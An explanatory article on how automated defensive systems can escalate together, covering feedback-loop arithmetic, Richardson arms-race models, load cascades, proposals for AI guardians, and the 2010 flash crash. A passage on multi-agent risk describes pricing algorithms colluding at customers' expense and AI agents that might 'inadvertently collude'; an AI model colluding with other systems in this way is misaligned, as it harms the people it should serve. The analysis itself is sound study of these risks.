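# Emergent escalation among interacting automated defensive systems

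## What are automated defensive systems, and what would it mean for them to escalate?

An automated defensive system detects threats to something it protects and responds without waiting for a person. Such systems disconnect overloaded power lines, block suspicious network traffic, halt runaway trading and shoot down missiles. Engineers usually design and test each system alone, but in use the systems share networks, markets and airspace with defences that other people built, and they can react to one another. Emergent escalation occurs when those reactions reinforce each other until they produce an outcome that no designer intended.

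In a hypothetical example, a hospital and the laboratory that analyses its blood samples exchange records over a network link. The hospital's security software guards against data theft by slowing the connection of any outside machine that requests an unusual number of records. The laboratory's software guards against tampering, so it treats late records as a sign of interference and requests fresh copies, using backup routes if the main one is slow. One evening a routine update delays the link by a few seconds, and the laboratory's software requests copies. The hospital's software detects a burst of requests, some from unfamiliar addresses, and slows the connection. This delays more records, so the laboratory's software sends more requests and the hospital's software tightens its limits again. After twenty minutes, the hospital's software cuts the link. The laboratory's software then classes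 the hospital as compromised and quarantines all the hospital's results, leaving doctors without them. No attacker took part, neither program malfunctioned, and both organisations wanted test results to reach doctors safely.

The definition at the top does not require intelligence, so it covers a simple electrical relay as well as a learned model. It excludes an alarm that only warns and a weapon that fires when an officer presses a button. The machine detects a "threat" through a measurement that its designers chose as a sign of danger, such as requests per minute, a falling price, or a current above some limit. This measurement often does not distinguish an attack from somebody else's defence.

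Engineers call a circle like the one between hospital and laboratory a feedback loop. Feedback is positive when it pushes a change further in the same direction, whether or not the result is good, and negative when it counteracts the change, as when a thermostat shuts off the heating in a room that has grown too warm. Damping is any feature that makes disturbances shrink over time. Friction damps the motion of a swing, and a cap on repeat requests might have damped the laboratory's loop with the hospital.

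Escalation is a sequence in which each system's protective response causes a stronger response from another. A loop can also continue without escalating, as at a dinner party described in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025). The host came from a culture in which a guest's plate must never be empty, and the guest from one in which a plate must never go back with food on it. The host kept serving and the guest kept eating until one of the two researchers, who was at the table, explained each person's custom to the other. The loop could have gone on much longer, but nothing in the story suggests that the helpings grew.

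### Four joint outcomes

Defences that work well alone can go wrong together in at least four ways. One is mutual escalation, which can occur with only two systems. Each system's response raises the other's measure of danger, which prompts a further response, as happened with the hospital and the laboratory.

In a threshold cascade, the effects need not return to the system that started them, and each machine may act only once. The cascade begins when a system protects itself by disconnecting or stopping, which puts more strain on those that remain. If the extra strain pushes a neighbour past its own limit, the neighbour withdraws too. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a 2025 article on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, describes a fictional chain of this kind set in July 2028. A minor bug takes down a major internet provider, and AI agents at many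 companies automatically start up servers at other cloud firms. Agents at those firms interpret the flood of requests as a possible cyberattack and lock new customers out. Companies that own servers switch over to them, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Self-driving cars pull over and block ambulances. The story starts with a misreading much like the hospital's, but it is more a cascade than an escalation because the load mostly moves onward, from the clouds to private servers to the grid to the roads. As fiction, it is not evidence that such a cascade is likely.

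Growing oscillation comes from late corrections. Suppose two battery stations try to hold a power grid's frequency steady, but act on readings several seconds old. When the frequency dips, both add power. Neither station's reading yet shows what the other has added, so together they overshoot, and then both cut back too far. Each correction is negative feedback and is right for the reading that prompted it, but the swings still widen if the delay is long enough and the corrections are strong enough.

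In the remaining case, many systems take the same action at once, though they need not have reacted to one another beforehand. Chiodo and Müller give the example of electricity companies that remotely control their customers' car chargers and appliances. Each company calculates that the small hours are the best time to switch everything on, because other demand is low. If they all reach the same answer, they add a huge load to the grid in the same minute. British grid operators deal with a milder version called TV pickup, the surge in demand when a popular programme ends and viewers put the kettle on. Operators can prepare for it by checking the broadcast schedule, but Chiodo and Müller observe that no such schedule exists for independently controlled devices. Although the companies in this example are trying to save money, defensive systems that share a trigger can also act in unison. A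 thousand firewalls with the same list of warning signs will close together, which may start a cascade.

None of the four strictly requires opposed aims. Rivalry does make mutual escalation easier to start, since each side has reason to expect the worst, and harder to stop, since neither wants to be the one to stand down. But two systems with the same aim can still fail if each follows a sound rule that conflicts with the other's, as an experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on different driving conventions. One learned the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned to pull over to the left, a convention the paper attributes to India. Their shared task was to clear a path. They failed in 31 of 40 simulated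 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers chose the conflicting rules deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in practice, and nothing in the experiment escalated.

In the same report, Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI systems by the systems' aims: miscoordination when the aims are identical, conflict when they overlap only in part, and collusion when the systems cooperate but should not. They list feedback loops separately, under "destabilising dynamics", one of several risk factors that they describe as largely independent of the agents' precise incentives. Escalation seems to belong there too, because it depends on whether one system's action affects another's measure of danger, which can happen between allied, rival or unrelated systems.

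Collusion is a different problem, though people easily confuse the two. Colluding systems cooperate, usually in secret, and gain at someone else's expense. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where the adoption of pricing algorithms raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, which drivers paid for. In the four outcomes above, nobody has to profit, and the systems may have no information about one another. The article on Schneier's site warns of agents that "inadvertently collude", which blurs this distinction. It matters because the remedies differ. Regulators fight collusion by limiting contact between the parties, but the hospital and the laboratory had too little contact, and a phone call between two duty engineers would probably have ended the trouble.

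### From one AI protector to several guardians

These outcomes would matter much more if machines were guarding against the destruction of civilisation. Some writers have proposed using advanced AI this way, and the older proposals gave the whole job to one machine.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a "Sysop" (short for system operator), a benevolent superintelligence that would act as a single underlying operating system for the Solar System. People could do as they liked with the matter they controlled, but an attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, for example, would fail. He argued for a single protector by considering what could go wrong if a series of AIs each founded its own independent community. If attack is stronger than defence, sooner or later one of the AIs would turn out to be an aggressor and take over every community that did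 not already have impregnable defences. If defence is stronger, a community that tortured its inhabitants could do so for ever, because nobody could get in to stop it. Yudkowsky treated his conclusion as provisional. If no single entity can be trusted with power, or if it is unsafe for everyone to depend on one system, a friendly AI would have to favour several independent civilisations instead.

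The "AI nanny" proposed in Goertzel (2011), *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, is a more modest machine. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing technologies that threaten its mission, avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. The purpose is to delay the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world unpredictably, until humanity has worked out how to make it go well. Goertzel argues that halting technology is impractical, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever greater harm, and that human institutions are losing the ability to monitor them. He also thinks a nanny would be much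 easier to build than a superintelligence that stays benevolent while it rewrites itself.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute the last point. According to *Nanny AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, they think a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a fully friendly AI. If they are right, building a nanny first gains little time. Goertzel concedes that there is also a political difficulty, because either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do now, or one party would have to install the machine without asking the others.

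In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that anyone could define human values in a way that people would generally accept, or build a system that they would trust to optimise the world. He also expects that an attempt to take control would provoke powerful actors to strike first. His alternative is a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, which together could do whatever a single general AI could do. Because developers can make the services diverse and independent, some can check, test and compete with others. Defensive services would also provide security. They would be prepared well before any hostile AI appeared, by having teams of AI systems attack and defend designs against one another. Drexler acknowledges the security dilemma, in which one state's protective measures look offensive to its neighbours and set off an arms race, and he specifies services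 that are impartial and "genuinely defensive". He largely leaves open how anyone would convince a nervous rival that the services met that description.

A guardian AI is an AI system that has the narrow task of preventing one kind of catastrophe and the authority to act on its own. One guardian might watch for engineered pandemics, another for attacks on vital computer networks, and another for accidental nuclear war. Drexler does not divide his security services this way, but most of his reasons for bounded services apply here too. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes a related option, a "net of AIs as AI police" in which many systems balance one another and stop any rogue from taking over. The paper lists Drexler's services under the "one AI" solutions, as a widely distributed technology without agency of its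 own. These proposals leave unclear whether a set of coordinated services counts as many systems or as one.

Supporters of dividing power among several guardians hope for three benefits. A narrow goal is easier to write down and test than "protect humanity". If one guardian fails or someone takes control of it, it holds only part of the power. Governments that would never accept one global overseer might accept a pandemic monitor with limited rights.

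The drawback is that the guardians still act on the same world. Suppose the pandemic guardian finds a suspicious order for synthetic DNA and disconnects the laboratory involved from its network. The cyberattack guardian then detects a laboratory suddenly going offline and a powerful program issuing commands inside the laboratory's systems, which looks like an attack. If it blocks that program, the pandemic guardian can no longer track a possible weapon, and its rules allow it to take stronger measures. A single protector might also misjudge the situation, but it would at least weigh both dangers together.

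Chiodo and Müller note that interactions grow with roughly the square of the number of systems. Five guardians make 10 pairs and ten make 45, although some pairs will have little in common. Drexler values independence between systems because it hinders collusion, but it also makes it harder for one guardian to predict another. He allows for services that coordinate other services. A strong coordinator could settle many clashes, but the stronger it is, the more it resembles the single protector. Drexler also warns that coupled services might develop "emergent, unintended" behaviour resembling that of an agent with its own goals. Escalation is a more ordinary worry because it can arise from a loop of systems reacting to one another, without any such collective agent.

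Nobody has built guardians of this kind, so there is no direct evidence of how several would behave together. Hammond and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers were still testing AI systems in isolation. The evidence has to come from machines that loosely resemble guardians: the trading programs of the 2010 flash crash, protective equipment in power grids, automated cyber and military defences, and AI agents in experiments. Many of the older machines follow fixed rules and cannot request information about what neighbouring systems are doing, as a capable guardian presumably could. Hammond and colleagues expect failures between systems with identical aims to become rarer as AI gets better at communicating, but they think greater capability may make the results worse where aims diverge. Either could apply to guardians. They would all protect the same people, but each would be responsible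 for preventing a different catastrophe, and a measure that lowers the risk of one may raise the risk of another.

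## How can systems with no shared goal drive one another to extremes?

A rule that makes sense alone can lead to an absurd result when a second rule responds to it. In spring 2011, two Amazon booksellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Eisen (2011) tracked the prices daily and worked out how the sellers' software set them. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

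Both rules had a plausible purpose. One kept profnath's copy slightly cheaper than bordeebook's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered one, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a profit. Some customers might pay extra because bordeebook had far more good reviews than profnath. Neither seller could expect to gain from a price in the millions, because nobody would pay it.

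Multiplying the two factors gives the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip round a feedback loop. Here 0.9983 × 1.270589 is about 1.268, so both prices rose by nearly 27 per cent a day and doubled in just under three days. When Eisen spotted the pattern, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at the same rate give a price within $100 of the actual peak, $23,698,655.93, reached on 18 April. Profnath's software only ever undercut its competitor, and anyone who tested it alone would have expected it to push prices down.

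On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had intervened, and bordeebook's software followed it down to $134.97. The loop gain was still 1.268, so the price would have returned to its peak in about 51 more days. But profnath dropped out of the contest within a week, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011). If both programs had updated every second instead of daily, the whole climb would have taken less than a minute.

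Hammond and colleagues mention the case in a footnote to their discussion of colluding price algorithms. It seems closer to escalation than to collusion, since the sellers made no money from it and one was trying to be the cheapest.

### Two guardians and an arms race

The booksellers' programs weren't defending anything, but the arithmetic is the same for machines that do. Suppose guardian X sets its level of alert at *a* times the level that guardian Y showed one step earlier, plus a steady outside push *s*, such as a trickle of false alarms. Y sets its level at *b* times X's:

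x(t+1) = a·y(t) + s

y(t+1) = b·x(t)

A disturbance in X returns to X only after passing through both rules, so the loop gain is a × b. If s = 1 and a = b = 0.9, the loop gain is 0.81. The first unit of push comes back to X as 0.81, then as 0.66, then as 0.53, while new false alarms keep arriving. The sum 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … equals 1/(1 − 0.81), so X settles at about 5.3. This level is stable, but it is more than five times the alert that the false alarms alone would cause. With a = b = 0.99, the loop gain is still below 1, and X settles at about 50.

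At a = b = 1.1, the loop gain is 1.21, so each echo is larger than the one before. X's alert rises from 1 to 2.21 to 3.67 over successive trips round the loop. It reaches 27 by the tenth value and 211 by the twentieth, and keeps growing without limit. If the false alarms stopped after ten rounds, the alert would still rise, because each guardian's response is enough to sustain the other's.

Whether the pair escalates depends on the loop gain, the product of a and b, so neither developer can tell from their own number alone whether the pair is safe. If X doubles whatever it detects from Y (a = 2) and Y responds weakly (b = 0.4), the loop gain is 0.8 and the pair settles down. If Y's developer then releases an update that raises b to 0.6, the loop gain becomes 1.2 and the pair keeps escalating, even though X has not changed.

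Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described the same sort of loop between nations in 1919. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations as:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which these levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson's a and b stand for "fatigue", the tendency of a country's own military burden to hold back further growth, not for responses as in the guardian model. The constants g and h are grievances that would lead a country to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

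The arms race settles at a stable level if ab > kl. Setting both rates of change to zero gives x = (ky + g)/a, so each extra unit of arms in the second country eventually adds k/a units in the first. Likewise, each extra unit in the first adds l/b units in the second. The loop gain is therefore kl/(ab), which is below 1 exactly when ab > kl. If a, b, g and h all equal 1, each country's arms level off at 2 when k and l are both 0.5 and at 10 when they are both 0.9, but grow without limit when they are both 1.1.

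Grievances affect the arms levels at which a stable pair of countries settles, but they do not appear in the stability condition. Two countries with no grievances (g = h = 0) will still race if kl exceeds ab and either has any arms to begin with. In Richardson's model, an arms race thus requires no hostile intention, only reactions that are strong compared with the restraints on arming.

Before 1914 Britain tried to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, which is the kind of response rule Richardson's model describes. Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two rival alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support. But Smith points out that the same curve could arise if each side's arms industry were driving its own budget, or if both sides were responding to a third country. He reports that most surveys find only limited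 evidence for stable equations of this type. Spending by India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997 fitted better, but the relation seemed to break down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

These doubts carry less weight for machines. Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That is a serious limitation for a theory of governments, but a fair description of a program that applies a fixed rule thousands of times before anyone looks at it. Engineers, unlike historians, can also test whether two systems were reacting to each other by running one again with the other switched off.

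### Stable in pairs, unstable in threes

Now suppose that at each step, every guardian sets its alert to 0.6 times the combined alert of the others. If two guardians both start at 10, they go to 6, then 3.6, and soon approach zero. With a third guardian, each responds to two others, so alert is multiplied by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 at each step. All three go from 10 to 12 to 14.4, and after ten steps each is at about 62. If only one guardian is disturbed at the start, the alert spreads to the others and the total grows at the same rate, from 10 to 12 to 14.4.

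For n guardians the factor is 0.6(n − 1), which is 0.6 for two guardians and 1.2 for three. The failure is hard to spot because no single loop among the three guardians has a gain above 1. A disturbance that travels from one guardian to another and back returns at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of its original size, and one that goes round all three returns at 0.216. But the loops overlap, so the returning disturbances add up.

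Every pair of these guardians would pass a laboratory test. Testing them in threes can also miss instability that appears only in larger groups. If the response is 0.3, the factor is 0.3 for a pair, 0.6 for three guardians and 0.9 for four, but 1.2 for five, which makes the group of five unstable. All 25 groups of two, three or four that can be drawn from those five are stable. Four guardians could therefore work together stably for years and then escalate when a fifth was added, even if the fifth had passed a test with each of them. Testing guardians individually is still useful, because one that is unstable alone will probably be unstable in a group too.

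*When Lanchester met Richardson* (MacKay, 2018) quotes Richardson's observation that three nations may be unstable together even though each pair is stable. Suppose all the nations have the same coefficients, with k measuring how strongly each responds to another's arms and a measuring how strongly it restrains its own. A pair is then stable when k is less than a, but a group of three is stable only when 2k is less than a.

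This result depends on each guardian responding to the sum of the others' alerts. If each responded to the average instead, the factor would stay at 0.6 however many guardians there were. The factor would also be lower if some guardians had no effect on others, or if one guardian's action reassured another. A pandemic guardian and a guardian against accidental nuclear war might have little effect on each other most of the time but become strongly linked in a crisis, for example if both needed the same communications network. A test on a quiet day could therefore miss the risk of escalation.

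Mobile network operators already face a mild form of this problem, because separate programs adjust the same radio equipment for different purposes. One may turn capacity up to move more data while another turns it down to save electricity. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, review methods for keeping such programs compatible and find no unified way to assure their combined behavior. In the open radio systems they discuss, existing safeguards mostly follow fixed rules, and some reverse a change only after performance has suffered. They add that a decision that was safe when an operator approved it can become unsafe because another program has changed the conditions the approval relied on. They propose a way to track these dependencies but do not test it on a working network.

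### Corrections that arrive too late

The loops so far have all been positive, but the two battery stations that steady a power grid's frequency rely on negative feedback. Let x be the error in the frequency, and suppose that each station removes a fraction of the error that it measured one step earlier. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

where k is the total strength of the correction. A single station has k = 0.6. If a second, identical station acts on the same stale reading, k becomes 1.2. The table starts with an error of 10 that lasts for two steps before the first correction arrives.

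| Step | One station (k = 0.6) | Two stations (k = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −14.0 |
| 4 | −4.4 | −11.6 |
| 5 | −3.2 | 5.2 |
| 6 | −0.6 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 1.7 | −10.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −25.5 |

One station overshoots a little and settles. With two stations, the error swings to −14, then 19.1, then −25.5, and reaches 33.3 at step 12. The problem starts at step 2, when the error is almost gone but the latest reading is still 10, so the stations make another full correction. In this equation, swings die away if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

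The swings would not grow without the delay. With up-to-date readings, the same two stations would take the error from 10 to −2 to 0.4, and it would be negligible within a few steps. Each station's engineers could truthfully report that their equipment had settled the grid in every trial. If they saw the growing swings and concluded that the correction was too weak, they would strengthen it and make the swings worse.

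Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, add a delay τ to Richardson's equations. Both countries respond to levels of arms as they were τ earlier, because intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory construction take time. Even if ab > kl, the balance is now stable only if τ is less than

π/(4(ab − kl)) × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))]

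For two identical countries, the longest tolerable delay reduces to π/(2(a + k)). With a = 1 and k = 0.5, the limit is about 1.05 units of time. With k = 0.9 it is about 0.83, so stronger reactions shorten the limit. The unit of time depends on how fast the countries adjust. If a is 1 per year, the limit is about a year, but for machines that adjust within a thousandth of a second, it would be about a thousandth of a second.

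Faria and Martynyuk also correct an earlier analysis by Hill, who had put the limit three times too high. Their conclusion that peace is impossible beyond a certain reaction time, even if both sides want it, is too strong as a claim about countries, because their equations assume that a government learns about its own arsenal as late as it learns about its rival's. If each side knew its own level at once and only information about the other arrived late, the pair would stay stable at any delay as long as ab > kl. Late self-restraint causes the swings, so a guardian that keeps an accurate record of its own recent actions might avoid them.

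Delay affects mutual alarm differently. If the loop gain is above 1, a longer delay means fewer rounds of escalation each hour and more time for a person to step in, as somebody apparently did with the booksellers. Adding delay can therefore help against one mechanism and aggravate another, which makes it harder to choose a damping method.

### When each failure adds to the load

A threshold cascade may have no gradual build-up. For example, ten units might share a load of 100 equally, so that each carries 10. Each unit disconnects to protect itself when its load exceeds its trip limit, and the limits run from 11 to 20 in steps of 1. All ten are below their limits when an unrelated fault removes the unit with a limit of 20.

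| Round | Units left | Load on each | Units that disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11.1 | limit 11 |
| 2 | 8 | 12.5 | limit 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 14.3 | limits 13 and 14 |
| 4 | 5 | 20.0 | limits 15 to 19 |
| End | 0 | – | – |

The five units that disconnect in the last round were well within their limits when the trouble began, but by the time they disconnect they are carrying twice their normal load.

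The outcome depends heavily on which unit fails first. If the unit with a limit of 11 had failed instead, the other nine would have carried 11.1 each, and none would have failed because the lowest remaining limit was 12. Losing the unit with a limit of 12 would have brought down one more. Losing any of the other eight ends in total collapse. The outcome depends just as much on the size of the load. At 98 instead of 100, the nine survivors would carry 10.9 each, and any single failure would be harmless. An operator who watched the load rise from 90 to 98 would therefore have no warning that, with a slightly higher load, one failure could bring down the whole system.

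The units had enough capacity to avoid the collapse. After the first fault, the nine remaining units could carry 135 between them, and even after two more had disconnected, the other seven could carry 112. The total fell below 100, to 85, only when the units with limits of 13 and 14 disconnected. The system could have kept carrying the load if the stronger units had taken a larger share. But each unit measured only its own load and protected itself by disconnecting, which shifted its load onto the others.

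The model is a simple member of a large family. Schweitzer (2017), in *A framework for cascade size calculations on random networks*, borrows its vocabulary from the study of fibre bundles, in which each fibre has its own threshold and fails when its load gets too high. *Understanding Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2010) describes a version in which every failure raises the load on all the other units by the same amount. Real power lines share load less evenly because the extra current on each line depends on the grid's layout. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) therefore assigns each survivor's extra load at random. Other versions pass load only to immediate neighbours. According to *Systemic Risk in a Unifying Framework for Cascading Processes on Networks* (2009), failures in such a network can split it into pieces that no longer pass load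 to one another, which may confine the damage.

In a cascade, the counterpart to loop gain is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. According to *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), the cascade spreads through the whole network if this number is at least one. In the ten-unit example, one fault leads to one disconnection, then one more, then two, then five. The ratio starts at 1 and then rises to 2 and 2.5 because the same load falls on fewer units each round. Someone who estimated the ratio from the first two rounds would have judged the situation borderline.

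Guardians that shared a workload could be in the same position as these units. Suppose ten AI systems screen orders for synthetic DNA, and each stops accepting orders when its queue grows so long that it might make mistakes. This rule is prudent for a single system, but if one system fails on a busy day, its orders pass to the others, which may shut down in turn until no orders are being screened.

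### What the simple models leave out

The runaway cases above can't continue forever, because every response has a maximum. Suppose the two guardians with a = b = 1.1 can't go above an alert level of 20. They climb to 20 and stay there even if the false alarms stop, because each guardian's alert level is high enough to keep the other at the maximum. Without the first false alarm, they would have stayed at zero indefinitely. The pair can therefore rest at either zero or 20, and returning it from 20 to zero takes a deliberate intervention. Whether the limit is reassuring depends on what happens at the maximum, which may be anything from an expensive book to the disconnection of every hospital in a country.

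When responses are delayed, the outcome depends on how the curve bends near the balance point. In Faria and Martynyuk's nonlinear arms race model, once the delay passes its limit, the countries may swing repeatedly within a limited range, which they regard as compatible with peace on average, or a small error may be enough to start runaway escalation.

The worked examples also omit learning. In them, a response of 0.6 stays at 0.6, but an adaptive system can change its response after testing. Hammond and colleagues note that Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, is guaranteed under modest conditions to find the best strategy when a program learns alone. When several programs use it against each other with partly conflicting aims, it can cycle without ever settling. Simulations of many learning agents often become chaotic, so tiny initial differences lead to completely different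 results. As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of this among the most advanced AI systems.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that capable systems will learn to calm one another down by default. In its mathematical model, some traders follow the herd, buying after a rise and selling after a fall. Others care only about profit and can trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out. Trading against the herd would damp price swings, but it always pays worse than staying out. Trading with the herd pays better the more others join in, so the profit-seekers end up either all joining or all staying out. Market makers, who earn a margin by being ready to buy and sell, do trade against the herd, but they all leave the market at the same moment once enough money is following it. Guardians would have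 different rewards from traders, and whether they learned to damp disturbances would depend on whether anyone had rewarded them for it.

Aldridge also shows that measures of volatility and trading volume can miss a dangerous loop. She compares a market in which traders amplify each price move with one in which they oppose it equally strongly. Both markets have the same trading volume and the same range and frequency of price changes from one period to the next. But if the traders' effect is as large as the typical effect of outside news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the amplifying market and 1.2 in the other. To distinguish the two, an observer has to check how often each price move goes in the same direction as the last. By her formula, 27 observations are enough to identify the direction of feedback this strong with 95 per cent confidence, but feedback a tenth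 as strong requires about 2,700 for the same guarantee. If this carries over to guardians, a loop will be hardest to detect while it is still weak and easiest to fix.

Finally, some systems can predict how others will respond, but this does not reliably prevent escalation. Arms races do not always end as Richardson's equations suggest. Physics World notes, for example, that nations sometimes go to the brink of war and then pull back. However, Smith cites work by Michael Intriligator, who derived equations of Richardson's type from each side's best strategies in a nuclear war, so actors who think ahead may still behave much as Richardson's equations describe.

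A guardian that could calculate the loop gain in advance would treat the two worked cases differently. At a gain of 0.81, it could predict that its alert would settle at about 5.3 and go there directly, which would save time but change little else. At 1.21, it would predict that both guardians would reach their maximum. It might then ignore the first false alarm and never start the climb, or it might go straight to its maximum to avoid being at a lower level than its neighbour. The better choice depends on what the neighbour will do, and the neighbour has to predict the guardian's choice too.

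## What happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010?

On the afternoon of Thursday 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Because exchanges record every trade, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, could study one of the markets involved second by second and see which accounts were on each side of each trade.

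That market was for E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of 500 large US companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000 and traded electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Investors used them to bet on the whole share market or to insure against a fall. Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so the market relies on market makers for liquidity, the ability to buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. High-frequency traders do a similar job with very fast programs and avoid building up large holdings. Arbitrageurs buy in one market and sell in another when prices differ, which keeps the E-mini's price in line with the shares in the index and with SPY, a fund that tracks it.

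### The fall in the futures market

The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff of the two agencies that regulate US futures and shares. Its executive summary, reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), times the events to the second in New York time. Traders were already nervous that day because of the debt crisis in Greece. By 2:30 p.m., before the order that later received most of the blame, the value of waiting buy orders in the E-mini market, which cushion prices against selling, had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

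That order came at 2:32, when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it already held. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm, according to a New York Times article quoted in Can Turtles Fly. The firm used a program that was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of similar size, the firm had combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

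A volume target is normally cautious, because it slows a seller down when few people are trading. But it treats volume as a sign of willing buyers, and on 6 May high volume did not mean there were many. High-frequency traders were probably among the buyers of the first contracts, and they built up a holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these to return to their usual low level. In the same few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, many times more than they ever held. As volume rose, the program sold faster, even though longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.

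The program and the fast traders formed a positive feedback loop. If each contract the program sold caused *v* contracts of trading in the same minute, as traders passed it from one to another, the program would respond a minute later by selling another 0.09 × *v* contracts. The loop gain, 0.09 × *v*, is above 1 if *v* is more than about 11. The program sped up as volume rose, which confirms the direction of the loop, but the record is not enough to determine whether the gain was above 1, because much of the trading would have happened without the program.

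With too few other buyers, the fast traders began buying from and selling to one another, which CFTC and SEC staff compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A program that measured volume would have registered unusually heavy trading, even though the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds.

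At 2:45:28 the CME's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that this safeguard, called Stop Logic, was built to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level (or buy once it rises to one). Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The pause applied if a chain would have moved the E-mini's price by more than six index points, then just over half a per cent. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then restarted the market with an auction, as it did every morning.

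The price stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The pause is a plausible reason, since the timing fits well and the pause gave slower buyers time to place orders while the fast traders could not trade with one another. But the episode had only one such pause, and there was no comparable market without one, so it is impossible to say how much further the price would otherwise have fallen. Bargain hunters might have stopped the fall a few seconds later even without the pause.

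The pace of the program's selling suggests that the return of buyers mattered more to the recovery than the end of the selling. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, averaging about 2,700 a minute during the fall. It sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, averaging more than 7,000 a minute while prices were rising quickly.

### How precautions emptied the share market

The pause covered only the E-mini. Arbitrageurs had already carried the selling into the share market by buying the falling futures and selling SPY or the underlying shares. SPY and the E-mini began to recover after 2:45, but many individual shares went on falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. But over 98 per cent of all shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of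 their 2:40 price. The extreme prices appeared where buyers or sellers had disappeared altogether, often as a precaution.

As an automated defence, many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved beyond a set limit. A sudden fall of several per cent might mean that a data feed is broken, and a program that keeps trading on false prices can ruin its owner in minutes. Each pause gave the firm's staff time to check. But the same fall triggered pauses at many firms, so a large share of the market's usual buyers stopped at about the same time. This was simultaneous action, one of the joint outcomes introduced earlier. It led to another, a threshold cascade, because with fewer buyers, prices then fell far enough to trouble the firms that remained.

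Trading firms took longer to restart than to stop. They told CFTC and SEC staff that before resuming they had to work out whether the prices were real, whether they had already lost too much that day, and whether their computers could handle the flood of orders. Because so many kinds of asset were falling together, some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. That inference was reasonable for each firm, but they were all partly observing the effects of one another's caution. Some firms withdrew completely, while others offered to trade smaller amounts or at worse prices. Some switched to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could cover only some of the shares.

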